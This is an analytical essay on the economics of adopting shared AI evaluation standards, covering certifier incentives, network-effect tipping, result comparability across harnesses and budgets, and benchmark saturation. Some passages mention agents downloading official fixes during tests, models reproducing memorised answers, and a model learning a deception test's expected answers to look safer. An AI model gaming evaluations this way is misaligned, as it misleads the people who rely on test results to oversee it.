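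A moderately tough test isn't necessarily a good compromise. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi analyse pass-or-fail tests of a product whose owner knows its quality. A tougher test is harder to pass, but passing it is more persuasive. They find that the owner does best with either the softest or the toughest test. If the same is true of AI developers, a standard whose toughness is halfway between two rivals could lose developers to both.

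Certifiers also choose how accurate to be. In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier earns a fixed fee per applicant, so it wants the accuracy that attracts the most applicants, which is about 71% in the example above. A certifier with a reputation for greater accuracy has a reason to become less careful, to win back sellers of bad products. Competition weakens this incentive if each seller can use only one certifier, because good sellers go to the more accurate one and bad sellers follow them. But it strengthens the incentive if sellers can hold several certificates, because each seller then applies to both certifiers, and the two tests together are too accurate to attract bad sellers unless one certifier becomes less careful. AI developers can hire several auditors, so they are closer to the second case.

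Replacing competing certifiers with a single one would not necessarily raise uptake either. *Test Design* finds that a monopolist certifier maximises its revenue by setting a higher standard and reducing the rate of testing. It also finds that simple pass-or-fail certificates dominate when sellers choose the test.

### Labels of uncertain strictness

Harbaugh and colleagues show that a pass persuades customers less when they don't know how hard it was to get. Suppose a product's quality and the quality a label requires are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaged over all possible requirements, customers who know the requirement expect a quality of 3/4 from a labelled product and 1/4 from an unlabelled one. Customers who don't know it expect 2/3 and 1/3. When they see the label, they conclude partly that the product is good and partly that the label must be easy to get.

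In this model, a company's payoff is the quality that buyers expect minus the cost of the label. When buyers expect every eligible company to have the label, it is worth 1/2 on average if buyers know how strict it is, but only 1/3 if they don't. Uncertainty therefore makes the label unsustainable at a cost of 0.4. At a cost of 0.2, eligible companies would still keep a label that everyone expected, but none would be the first to adopt one that buyers didn't expect, because doing so would raise buyers' estimate of the company's quality only from 1/2 to 2/3. On average, this start-up problem wouldn't exist if buyers knew the required level.

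Adding more labels makes each one less informative. If companies display the toughest label they can get, but buyers can't tell which labels are tough, any label proves only that a company meets the easiest standard. With four such labels, an unexpected label raises buyers' estimate of a company's quality from 0.5 to just 0.58, and the increase shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows. A company with a poor reputation gains least, because buyers doubt any label it can earn. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member. They cite the European Union's Flower ecolabel. In some product categories no major manufacturer had obtained it, and surveys suggested that people understood it far less well than national and regional labels.

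Better tools can cause this confusion when they make a test harder or easier without changing its name. Anthropic's changes to its virology test and its CB-2 threshold affected only Anthropic's own measures, but revising a shared standard in the same way could confuse the standard's readers.

Harbaugh and colleagues say their model fits consumer markets best, because business buyers have strong incentives to find out exactly what a certificate means. Government agencies and large companies that buy AI services can also hire people to read the test documents. A second remedy is to make one label the obvious choice, so that buyers expect it from every company that qualifies. A company that displays a different label then reveals that it couldn't get the expected one. This can restore some of the lost information even if the chosen label isn't the strictest.

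### Converters between standards

A converter translates between two standards, so that users of one get part of the benefit of the other. For instance, it might estimate what a model tested under an older standard would have scored under a newer one. A converter can raise uptake by making both standards more useful, but Sen, Jin and colleagues (2009) show in *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* that it can also lower the uptake of either standard, or of the two combined.

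In their model, each user chooses an older technology, a newer and better one, or neither. The two technologies are worth

*U*₁ = *θq*₁ + *x*₁ + *α*₁*βx*₂ − *p*₁

*U*₂ = *θq*₂ + *βx*₂ + *α*₂*x*₁ − *p*₂.

Here *q* is a technology's quality, *p* its price and *x* the share of people using it. The number *θ* measures how much a user cares about quality and is spread evenly across users from 0 to 1. Each user of the newer technology adds *β* times as much network benefit as each user of the older one. The converter has efficiency *α*₁ for users of the older technology and *α*₂ for users of the newer one, where 0 means no converter and 1 a perfect one. Users pick whichever technology is worth more to them, or neither if both have negative value.

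In one of their examples, the older technology has a quality of 1.9 and a price of 0.9, the newer one has a quality of 4.3 and a price of 2.7, and *β* is 1.2. Only users of the newer technology have a converter. The first three rows of the table follow this example. The last row uses the same equations but gives everyone a perfect converter.

| Converter | Use the older technology | Use the newer technology | Use neither |
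|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One-way, 45% efficient | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| One-way, perfect | 6% | 50% | 44% |
| Two-way, perfect | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The one-way converter lets people who move to the newer technology keep contact with users of the older one, but those users lose contact with them. Each departure therefore makes the older technology less valuable, and the people who care least about quality eventually give up on both technologies. Sen and colleagues prove that improving the newer technology's converter can reduce total adoption only if *α*₁*β* is less than 1, meaning that a user of the older technology gains less from a user of the newer one than from another user of the older one.

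Improving the *older* technology's converter can reduce total adoption only if *α*₁*β* is greater than 1. The older technology's users then benefit more from people on the other network than from each other, so each person who switches to the older technology makes them worse off. In a second example, with different prices and qualities, raising this converter's efficiency from 85% to 100% lowers the older technology's share from 64% to 61% and the newer one's from 28% to 22%. The same condition can also lead users to switch back and forth indefinitely, which never happens in the model without a converter. Improving the newer technology's converter can never reduce the newer technology's own share.

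A good converter that works in both directions can remove the problem (last row of the table). Evaluation results seem well suited to such conversion. Once a developer's score and a way to translate it are both public, any customer can compare two developers' AI models, even if the developers follow different standards. Also, in the model behind the table, nobody can use both technologies, but a real developer can run two sets of tests. A fall like the one in the table is most plausible where running both sets is too expensive and the translation helps the developers on only one side.

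### Waiting for the next version

Better tools can reduce uptake before anyone has used them. Farrell and Saloner found in their 1986 paper on installed bases that the timing of an announcement can decide whether a new, incompatible technology replaces an old one, because people who know the new one is coming may wait for it.

Suppose setting up the tests for the current version of a standard costs a developer 3, and following it then brings a net benefit of 2 with each model released. When a better version arrives, the developer will switch to it, at a further set-up cost of 3. If the developer expects to release only one model before then, it waits, because joining now would bring a benefit of 2 for a cost of 3. If it expects to release two, the benefit rises to 4 and it joins. Since the developer will switch anyway, its decision to join now depends on how soon the new version will arrive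 and how much of the set-up work it will have to repeat, not on how good the new version will be.

Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss from waiting if their work carries over. If two thirds of the set-up work also counts towards the new version, joining now leaves the developer better off by 1, even with only one release left before the revision. Frequent releases help too. Anthropic released new models in both September and November 2026, and at that pace a developer would release several models before a revision due in a year. Waiting makes more sense for someone buying an expensive machine that has to last ten years.

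Network effects can turn a short wait into a lasting loss of adoption. With the six developers and *v* = 2, the critical mass is three. If four of the six pause until the next version appears, the remaining two will stay, but adoption won't grow again by itself. *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters* finds that a technology's critical mass depends on its compatibility with the existing standard as well as on its efficiency, so a more efficient new version won't necessarily have a smaller critical mass. A converter can also prolong the wait. Sen and colleagues cite work by Jay Pil Choi in which converters sometimes block the move to a new technology, because users of the old one no longer fear being stranded.

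Developers may also choose not to adopt a tool because they expect others to take the gains. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) models a seller that can pay for a technology that lowers its production costs, and a buyer that can't see whether it has. If the saving is large, the buyer may offer a low price that only a seller with the new technology could accept. The seller then keeps too little of the saving to be sure of recovering its investment, so it adopts only some of the time. A bigger saving can therefore make adoption less likely. This could apply to testing software that a developer uses privately to cut its costs. It fits a shared standard less well, because developers that follow the standard publish their results and customers can see who has adopted it.

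### Telling the causes apart

A fall in the number of adopters looks much the same whatever caused it, but its timing and what developers do after leaving should depend on the cause. The table includes free-riding on others' protection for comparison.

| Cause | When uptake falls | What the missing developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Better in-house tests | After in-house tools improve; suddenly if everyone's improve | Go on testing privately, at least as thoroughly as before |
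| Fear of failing | After the shared test becomes more sensitive or failures become public | Test privately or not at all; return if failures become confidential |
| A more lenient certifier | After the standard becomes stricter or an easier one appears | Get a certificate elsewhere |
| Uncertain strictness | After labels multiply or a test changes under the same name | Give up the label, because customers pay little or nothing extra for it |
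| A converter | After someone releases or improves it | Some switch standards; those who value testing least drop both |
| Waiting | After an announcement, before the new version appears | Join when it appears |
| Free-riding on protection | After risk from others has dropped | Rely on others' protection; return if the risk rises |

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect. If developers leave after a new version is announced but before it is released, they may be reacting to what they expect of it, but its actual sensitivity and cost savings cannot have affected them yet. A year-end count of members would not show when they left. *Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption* (Ryan and Tucker, 2006) uses detailed data on the adoption of a videoconferencing technology to study the role of expectations. A similar record for an evaluation standard would need the date on which each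 developer joined, left or changed version.

The next step is to check whether the developers that left are still testing privately. If they are, that rules out a loss of concern for safety, but they may have left either because their own tests are better or because they feared having a failure published. Changing one rule at a time can separate these two explanations. If the standard kept the same test but let a developer that fails keep its result confidential while it fixes the flaw, developers that feared publication would have a reason to return, while those with better tests would gain very little. Accepting results from developers' own tools, while still publishing failures, should instead appeal mainly to those with better tests.

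With only six or so developers, two causes could easily operate at once, and a single departure may fit several rows of the table. The companies' own explanations won't show why a developer left, since one that expected to fail would have every reason to say that its in-house tests were better. Its private results would be more informative. If an auditor saw from them that the developer had been failing the shared test shortly before it left, fear of failing would be the likelier explanation.

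## Testing the compatibility assumptions

The example of the six developers relies on seven assumptions from the network models, including that every adopter benefits from every other adopter, that adopters don't compete, and that the product's quality doesn't change. An AI evaluation standard meets few of the seven in full. Some can fail without changing the prediction much, but the failure of one could remove the critical mass altogether.

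### Comparable results

In Katz and Shapiro's model, products are compatible if their users all belong to one network. Developers that follow an evaluation standard form one network if customers can compare the developers' results to learn which model is safer. Running the same test doesn't guarantee this, because the score also depends on how each developer runs it.

An AI agent's score can vary between runs even when the set-up stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. Differences in hardware limits add to this variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of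 command-line work, between runs with strict limits on memory and processing power and runs with no limits. The model, tasks and other software were the same. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the set-ups match.

Suppose two models truly differ by 3 points, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, slightly less than Bjarnason and colleagues found for reruns. The worse model will score higher 8% of the time. If differences in set-up double that standard deviation, it will score higher 24% of the time. If the true gap were 20 points, the better model would almost always score higher in both cases.

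How much work a developer lets its model do matters far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets users choose how much its models reason before answering. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising this setting lifted the model's score on one set of competition mathematics problems from 25.3% to 65.6%, but barely changed scores that were already near the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect in hacking tests. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs to do the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the institute raised the limit on each task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

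The evidence is more divided about the *harness* (or scaffold), the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and manages its memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Since single runs vary so much, some of this gap could be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning without changes. No harness was consistently best, but OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

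*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the harness, but only 2.7% to the model, which is the figure that matters to someone comparing models. The harness seems to make little difference on average, but a customer choosing between two models may have come across an unusual pairing of model and harness in which it matters more.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined tests of safety rather than ability, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When Gringras removed the multiple-choice options from otherwise identical questions, measured safety rose by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model scored the open ones, so the increases reflect the scoring as well as the format. One harness, which divides a question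 among several copies of a model, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety on sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, changing the difference between their scores by 35.6 points.

Two developers running otherwise identical evaluations would be giving different tests if only one let its agents reach the internet. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

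A standard could prevent most of these problems by fixing the settings, but it would then have to choose them. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI limited its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens partly to keep results comparable. AISI later found that this limit hid much of what the models could do. A common limit also favors some developers over others, because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, so readers can compare the models at any of those budgets, but testing this way makes a standard more expensive to follow. Some harness tools also adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside evaluator can't correct, so the research group Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for each pairing of model and tool.

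If developers run the same test in incompatible ways, the standard is in effect several smaller ones. Take the six developers with costs from 3 to 8 and *v* = 2, and suppose they use three different set-ups, with two developers in each. All six count as adopters, but each can compare its results with only one other, so it gets 4 instead of 12. That covers only the two lowest costs, so the other four developers leave, and the last two stay only if they happen to use the same set-up. Tools that run an identical set-up for everyone, or record the settings with every score, could therefore increase uptake more than tools that make each developer's private testing more thorough.

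### Rivals who adopt

In Katz and Shapiro's model, the adopters are buyers, who lose nothing when somebody else buys the same product. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a developer might prefer a standard that its rivals don't use.

Internet providers faced a similar choice in 1997, when two groups of manufacturers launched competing versions of the 56K modem, which downloaded data up to twice as fast as earlier modems. The two versions performed identically but didn't work together. A customer whose modem didn't match the provider's equipment could connect only at the old speed. People in the industry expected providers to settle on one version.

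*Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) examined how more than 2,200 internet providers in 2,300 local calling areas chose between two competing standards. Customers almost always used a provider they could reach with a local call, so the same contest took place in many partly separate markets. If four providers each chose by tossing a coin, they would split two against two 37.5% of the time. Real providers split evenly more often than independent choices of this kind would predict.

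This pattern could have other causes, such as differences between areas or providers, so the economists estimated a model of each provider's choice that accounted for local demographics, the provider's own characteristics and its decisions in other areas. Providers' territories overlapped only partly, so they faced different numbers of competitors for reasons unrelated to modems. The economists again found that a provider was less likely to adopt a technology when more of its local competitors had adopted it.

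Sales to consumers and providers stayed well below what the market could have supported until the International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for telephone networks, introduced a third version, which spread quickly. Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, shows how the earlier stalemate could sustain itself. In the model, companies divide between two technologies and consumers put off buying either, whereas with a single technology everyone adopts at once. Augereau and colleagues only speculate that the stalemate arose because providers avoided their rivals' choice, but they are more confident that providers did avoid it. *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading in this case, and looks instead at coordination costs and the negotiations at the Union.

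A provider could win customers who owned the less common modem by supporting it, but AI customers don't own anything that works with only one test. An AI developer would more likely choose a different test to avoid a comparison it expected to lose. If so, the developers with the worst scores have the most reason to leave a common standard, and the leader has a reason to stay.

Rivalry has to be fairly strong to matter. Suppose that each fellow adopter reduces a developer's benefit by *r*, because the standard no longer sets it apart. With *v* = 2 and *n* adopters, each then gets

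2*n* − *r*(*n* − 1).

If *r* is 0.5, each of the six developers gets 9.5 and all still adopt. If *r* is 1, each gets 7, so the developer with a cost of 8 leaves, and the others follow one at a time until none are left. Full adoption holds as long as *r* is at most 0.8. If *r* were greater than 2, the decisions would be strategic substitutes and there would be no tipping.

### Six developers instead of thousands

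Dong and Wu study banks, and Lelarge and Bolot study computer users. Both groups are so large that one member's decision doesn't noticeably change total uptake. With six developers, each decision changes uptake by about 17 percentage points.

This makes a standard easier to start. With *v* = 2, the three developers with the lowest costs could each promise to adopt if the other two did. They would get 6 each, which covers their costs of 3, 4 and 5, and the rest would then want to join. Nobody could arrange such a deal among thousands of telephone subscribers. Farrell and Klemperer point out that informal talks, institutions and choosing in turn can help adopters form the same expectation. They add that sellers of network products give the best terms to *pivotal* adopters, those whose choice sways the others. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, which shows that two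 leading rivals can make a direct arrangement.

Being pivotal also gives a developer bargaining power. In the earlier example of a worthwhile standard that couldn't sustain itself, full adoption collapsed because the developer with a cost of 8 got a benefit of only 7.5. The other five gain 12.5 together from the standard, so they could cover that developer's loss of 0.5, for instance by lending it staff or computing power. But if the developer knows that the others stand to lose 12.5, it can demand far more than 0.5. It might ask for an easier test instead of money. Uptake would then stay at six, but customers would learn less from the standard.

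The modem case shows that having few parties does not guarantee agreement. Only two groups of manufacturers backed the rival versions, but they didn't agree on one until an outside body stepped in. Antitrust law may also make AI companies wary of negotiating, particularly about common thresholds for release. The group that negotiates could also be smaller than six, because participation in outside assessment is voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, as Brundage and colleagues note.

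Percentages from models of large populations mean little here, so someone trying to reach the critical mass should ask which particular companies would join together.

### Several standards at once

In the models of Katz and Shapiro, Sun and Guo, and Sen and colleagues, each user chooses at most one technology, but AI developers routinely run many tests. DeepSeek, for instance, reported results for a single model on eight reasoning benchmarks and on tests of its work as an agent.

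Lock-in is weaker when developers can run both standards. In the earlier example from Sun and Guo's model, an old standard of quality 3 kept out a new one of quality 5 because the network effect was also 3. Suppose developers can now run both, but the tests overlap so much that the new standard adds only 2 to what a developer gets from the old one. Each developer will still add it, without waiting for the others, if running it costs less than 2. Once everyone has added it, the new standard is worth 8 on its own, and developers can drop the old one when it is no longer worth its cost.

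Running a second standard is cheap if it uses multiple-choice questions, but not if it uses long practical tasks. AISI finds that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Running two standards will therefore be harder if both rely on the long tasks that best reveal what advanced models can do. Liu and Han also found that, for one model, the same tasks cost 3 to 4 times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

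Another disadvantage, which the models leave out, is that a developer that runs many tests can publish only the most flattering result. Suppose it runs five equally good tests of the same ability, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it publishes only the highest score, it will overstate its model's ability by 3.5 points on average, which is more than the leads that Anthropic says to distrust. A standard can prevent this selective reporting by requiring participants to say in advance which results they will publish.

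Running several tests doesn't solve the start-up problem either, because a developer that gets nothing from being a standard's only adopter still has no reason to go first.

### Tests that wear out

In the simple network models, a product's quality stays fixed, but a test loses quality as AI models start to score near the maximum (*saturation*) or as its questions and answers leak into training data.

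OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had checked every task, and developers widely reported their scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks required a particular way of writing the fix that the task description didn't mention, or tested for features it didn't ask for. Second, every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory.

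The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited, so OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that failed all of these could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Later results suggest that models no longer fail all of them. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 492 of the tasks, without internet access, and it solved 458. At most 418 of the tasks were free of the flaws that OpenAI found, so the model must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the original repairs or guessed what the checks required. Either way, a score this high measures something besides skill at repairing software.

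OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it had found some leakage there too. By October that test had a second version, described in its title as a "cleaner, harder-to-game" benchmark. Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.0, which removes saturated tasks, repairs others and recalibrates the time and memory that agents get. Safety tests also become too easy. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its main set of hacking tests, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

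How much this matters depends on what the test measures. A near-perfect score on a hacking test still indicates that a model is dangerous, although it no longer shows which of two models is more dangerous. If the answers to such a test leak, the model will look more capable than it is, and its developer may take unnecessary precautions. Leakage is worse in a test of good behaviour, such as whether a model deceives people, because a model that has learned the expected answers will look safer than it is.

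Suppose the quality of the six developers' standard starts at *v* = 2 and falls by 0.1 every three months. Full adoption lasts only while *v* is at least 1.33, the quality at which six adopters provide a benefit of 8. Nobody leaves in the first 18 months. At 21 months, *v* is 1.3, the developer with the highest cost drops out, and the others follow until none remains. As with improving in-house tests, uptake doesn't fall until the collapse begins, so the quality of the test is a better guide to how long a standard will last.

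Developers are more likely to move to a new test than to stop testing. Old tests can also stay in use. Epoch AI now labels the test "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still publishes results from it, and Liu and Han were still using it in October 2026. A fall in the number of developers using one version of a standard may therefore be a sign of proper maintenance. But if the replacement arrives only after developers have begun to leave, it may have to reach a critical mass again.

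### Endorsement and practice

A developer can endorse an evaluation standard without following it, follow only part of it, or quietly drop it with its next model. Telephone adoption is easier to track because the phone company knows who has subscribed, and subscribers usually stay for a while.

Partial use is common even with a simple test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's performance on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. They left out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their computers. The omissions did little harm. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, which it calculates would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But a developer could inflate its score substantially by leaving out tasks it expected its model to fail.

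Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and often omit the methods, so outsiders often can't tell how a system was evaluated. Most assessments also cover a system at only one point in time. Companies frequently update their systems without giving evaluators access for a new assessment, and a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can then hold a certificate for a product that differs from the one it now sells.

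Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, expects the same difficulty with a proposed code of conduct for safety researchers. Navaie treats its adoption as a coordination problem in which the first to adopt is at a disadvantage, and warns that compliance could become a ritual. Navaie proposes remedies including spot checks and a lottery that selects work for independent verification. In a pilot sample of ten research papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. This suggests that independent checking is uncommon in this field, though the sample is tiny, only Navaie scored it, and it covers papers rather than companies' tests.

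False endorsements can waste other developers' money, but they can also help a standard to start. Suppose again that *v* = 2, and that the developers with costs of 3 and 4 follow the standard while those with costs of 5 and 6 only claim to. The developer with a cost of 7 sees four apparent adopters and joins, expecting a benefit of 10. There are really only three adopters, including itself, so it gets 6 and leaves. But if the developer with a cost of 8 joins at the same time, there are four real adopters, each gets 8, and both newcomers can stay. The false claims have then pushed real adoption past the critical mass, so the two developers that were pretending would also gain by following the standard.

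This depends on good timing, and developers that have wasted money once will be harder to persuade again. A more basic problem is that uptake is hard to measure. A count of endorsements can overstate how widely developers use the standard, and a count from last year may describe models that are no longer on sale.

### Who reads the results

Users of a network product often benefit from each other only indirectly, which economists call an *indirect network effect*. In one of Farrell and Klemperer's examples, users want an operating system with plenty of applications, and programmers write applications for systems with plenty of users. Similarly, a credit card company with many cardholders finds it easier to recruit shops, and having many shops helps it recruit cardholders.

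An evaluation standard works mostly in this way. A developer gains mainly when customers, insurers, investors and regulators understand and trust its own test results, and gains little from a rival's results. These groups have more reason to learn a format that many developers use. Brundage and colleagues describe how this might work in insurance. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI because they can't assess the risk. Standardised audits would give them data to set prices, and they could offer better terms to businesses that build their products on audited models. Those businesses would then have a reason to prefer such models, even if they never read an audit.

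An indirect effect can produce the same tipping as a direct one. Suppose there are six large readers. The first will learn the format if one developer uses it, the second if two do, and so on. Each reader who learns it is worth 2 to every adopter. With *n* adopters, *n* readers learn the format, so each adopter gets 2*n*, as in the example with *v* = 2, and the critical mass is again three. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta's study of video game consoles shows that indirect effects can concentrate a real market.

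The prediction changes if an important reader doesn't wait for developers to adopt. Suppose a government department buys only from developers that report in the agreed format, and its business is worth 8 to each of them. All six will adopt regardless of what the others do, so there is no critical mass to reach. A smaller customer could also lead all six to adopt. If its business is worth only 3 to each developer and *v* is still 2, the developer with a cost of 3 adopts on its own and the rest follow, as in the earlier example of adoption that starts by itself.

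Some readers don't need comparisons. An insurer might want to know only whether a model meets a minimum level of safety, and one developer's result is enough for that. An adopter's benefit would then hardly depend on whether its rivals also adopt the standard.

Which tools raise uptake also depends on what readers want. Developers may prefer a cheap, private test, but an insurer will consider only one that is hard to manipulate. A grader that halves the cost of testing but leaves the results just as hard to understand would help developers but not insurers. Clearer reports could attract readers even if testing became no cheaper. Independent testing organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, show that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it. It is uncertain whether AI's customers will behave this way, since Brundage and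 colleagues argue mainly from other industries.

### Which failures matter most

The table starts with the failures that can remove the critical mass or break up a standard, and ends with those that mainly change how a standard starts or competes. This order is a judgement based on the examples above. It would change if, for instance, competition between developers proved as strong as it was between internet providers.

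| Assumption | Does it hold for AI evaluations? | Effect on the prediction if it fails | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit comes from other adopters | Mostly not; it comes from people who read the results | A reader that doesn't wait can remove the critical mass; otherwise adoption still tips | Argument from other industries by Brundage and colleagues |
| Results on the same standard are comparable | Only if the standard fixes or discloses effort, budget, format and access | Full uptake on paper can hide several small networks, each too small to last | Measurements by AISI and Gringras; Liu and Han find smaller effects for harnesses |
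| Quality is stable | No | Uptake can stay high and then collapse, unless a replacement arrives in time | OpenAI's audit |
| Adopters don't compete | No, though the strength of the effect is unknown | Strong rivalry can unravel full adoption or split developers between standards | Augereau and colleagues, on modems |
| Adoption is visible and lasting | Only partly | Developers and observers misjudge how close the standard is to its critical mass | Reporting gaps found by Brundage and colleagues |
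| Adopters are many and small | No | A few developers can start the standard by agreement, but one can hold out for concessions | Number of leading developers; theory |
| Each user picks one standard | No | Lock-in weakens; the start-up problem remains | Developers' published results |

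## Reading the adoption record

A list of the developers that follow a standard, with the date each one started, would show whether uptake is growing, flat or falling. Such a list is hard to compile because developers announce their promises at public events but describe their actual tests in long technical reports that appear only when they release a model. It is therefore much easier to count the developers that have promised to follow a standard than those that do follow it.

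### Counting adopters

The first step is to pick one part of the standard: the test questions, the software, the reporting format, the threshold or the auditor. A developer may use the shared version of one part and none of the others, so whether it has "adopted the standard" often has no single answer. Whether it published results from the agreed questions for its newest model is a narrower question that does have one.

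The best evidence of adoption is the report released with each model. Suppose five of six developers have endorsed a test, four have mentioned it in a model report, three ran it on their newest model, and two of those three published every result the standard requires. Only those two count as adopters, because adoption includes reporting in the agreed form.

A developer that publishes nothing in the agreed format hasn't adopted the format, but one that doesn't name its testing software may still be using the shared program. The count for software should therefore be a range. If two of six developers name the shared program, three name another and one names none, uptake is two or three out of six.

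The record needs three dates for each adopter: when it promised to use the standard, when it first did so, and when it first published a result. Using only publication dates can make adoption appear to jump when it actually rose gradually. If three developers start using a test in January, February and March, but all publish their first results with model releases in April, uptake will appear to rise from zero to three in a single month.

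The share also depends on which companies could have adopted, so it is best to fix that list before counting. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, so the share is 100% if the list includes only signatories. Felstead lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of those six signed. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) names fifteen companies that made earlier voluntary commitments, and five of them signed the accord.

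### When a jump isn't tipping

Uptake of those earlier promises, for example, looks like tipping. In July 2023, seven companies committed to steps that included internal and external testing before release, and by 12 September fifteen had done so. In a network model, adoption grows this way once a standard has passed its critical mass.

But the White House secured both sets of commitments, so the eight newcomers may have joined either because the first seven had or because the government asked them. Several of them, such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, weren't competing to build the most capable models, so they had little reason to worry about their test scores being compared with OpenAI's.

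Uptake can also jump when developers ignore each other. Suppose six developers have adoption costs between 5.1 and 5.9, and the benefit of adopting rises by 1 every quarter because customers are becoming more cautious. Nobody adopts when the benefit is 5, but all six adopt a quarter later, when it reaches 6. The jump occurs because the developers have similar costs.

With so few companies, adoptions can also cluster by chance. If six developers each adopted in a random quarter over two years, at least three would adopt in the same quarter 23% of the time.

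A new law is the most obvious common cause. The six developers from earlier have costs from 3 to 8, and none has adopted at first. Suppose a law makes adoption worth an extra 8 to every developer it covers. The table compares the results when rivals' choices don't matter and when each adopter also brings every adopter a benefit of *v* = 2.

| What the law does | Adopters if rivals don't matter | Adopters if *v* = 2 |
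|---|---|---|
| Covers the three developers with the lowest costs | 3 | 6 |
| Covers all six | 6 | 6 |
| Covers all six, then lapses | 0 | 6 |

If a law covers every developer, the adoption record looks the same with or without tipping while the law is in force. Evidence of tipping should therefore come from developers the law didn't cover, or from what adopters do after it ends.

Research on medicine shows how easily an adoption record can be misread. A study of American doctors in the 1950s concluded that they had begun prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline partly because their colleagues had. *Medical Innovation Revisited*, a 2001 paper by Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien, added data on the drug companies' advertising, and the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared.

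Companies may also adopt together because they have struck a deal. Each then joins only because the others do, so their choices really are linked. But tipping requires more companies to follow, and a deal among six doesn't show that a seventh would.

### Shared software, a shared test and an exchange

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its free and open-source testing software, in May 2024. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation by feeding questions or tasks to a model, giving the model tools when needed, and scoring the answers. Anyone can use it to run their own tests, so developers that adopt Inspect need only have the software in common.

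Some of Inspect's clearest adopters are organisations that test other companies' models. Epoch AI uses it for its benchmark results. METR had built its own testing program, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect, which it used to update its time-horizon measurements in January 2026. This counts against the worry about outside options, because METR gave up good in-house software when a shared program became good enough.

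METR has stronger reasons than an AI developer to switch to shared evaluation software. It doesn't sell AI models, so it loses no customers by using the same software as everyone else, and common software makes its results easier for others to check. Download figures are weak evidence of adoption by developers, because one company can download a program thousands of times and many of the users are students and academics.

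MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of computer hardware, launched version 1.0 of AILuminate, a shared test, in December 2024. The test covers twelve kinds of harmful response, including help with violent crime, and gives each system one of five grades, from poor to excellent. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically for the test.

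When AILuminate launched, MLCommons itself published the first grades, including those for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A grade shows that somebody tested the model, but its developer need not have changed anything, so these results don't establish that the industry had adopted the test. A better measure of uptake would be the number of developers that include AILuminate grades in their own reports for successive model releases.

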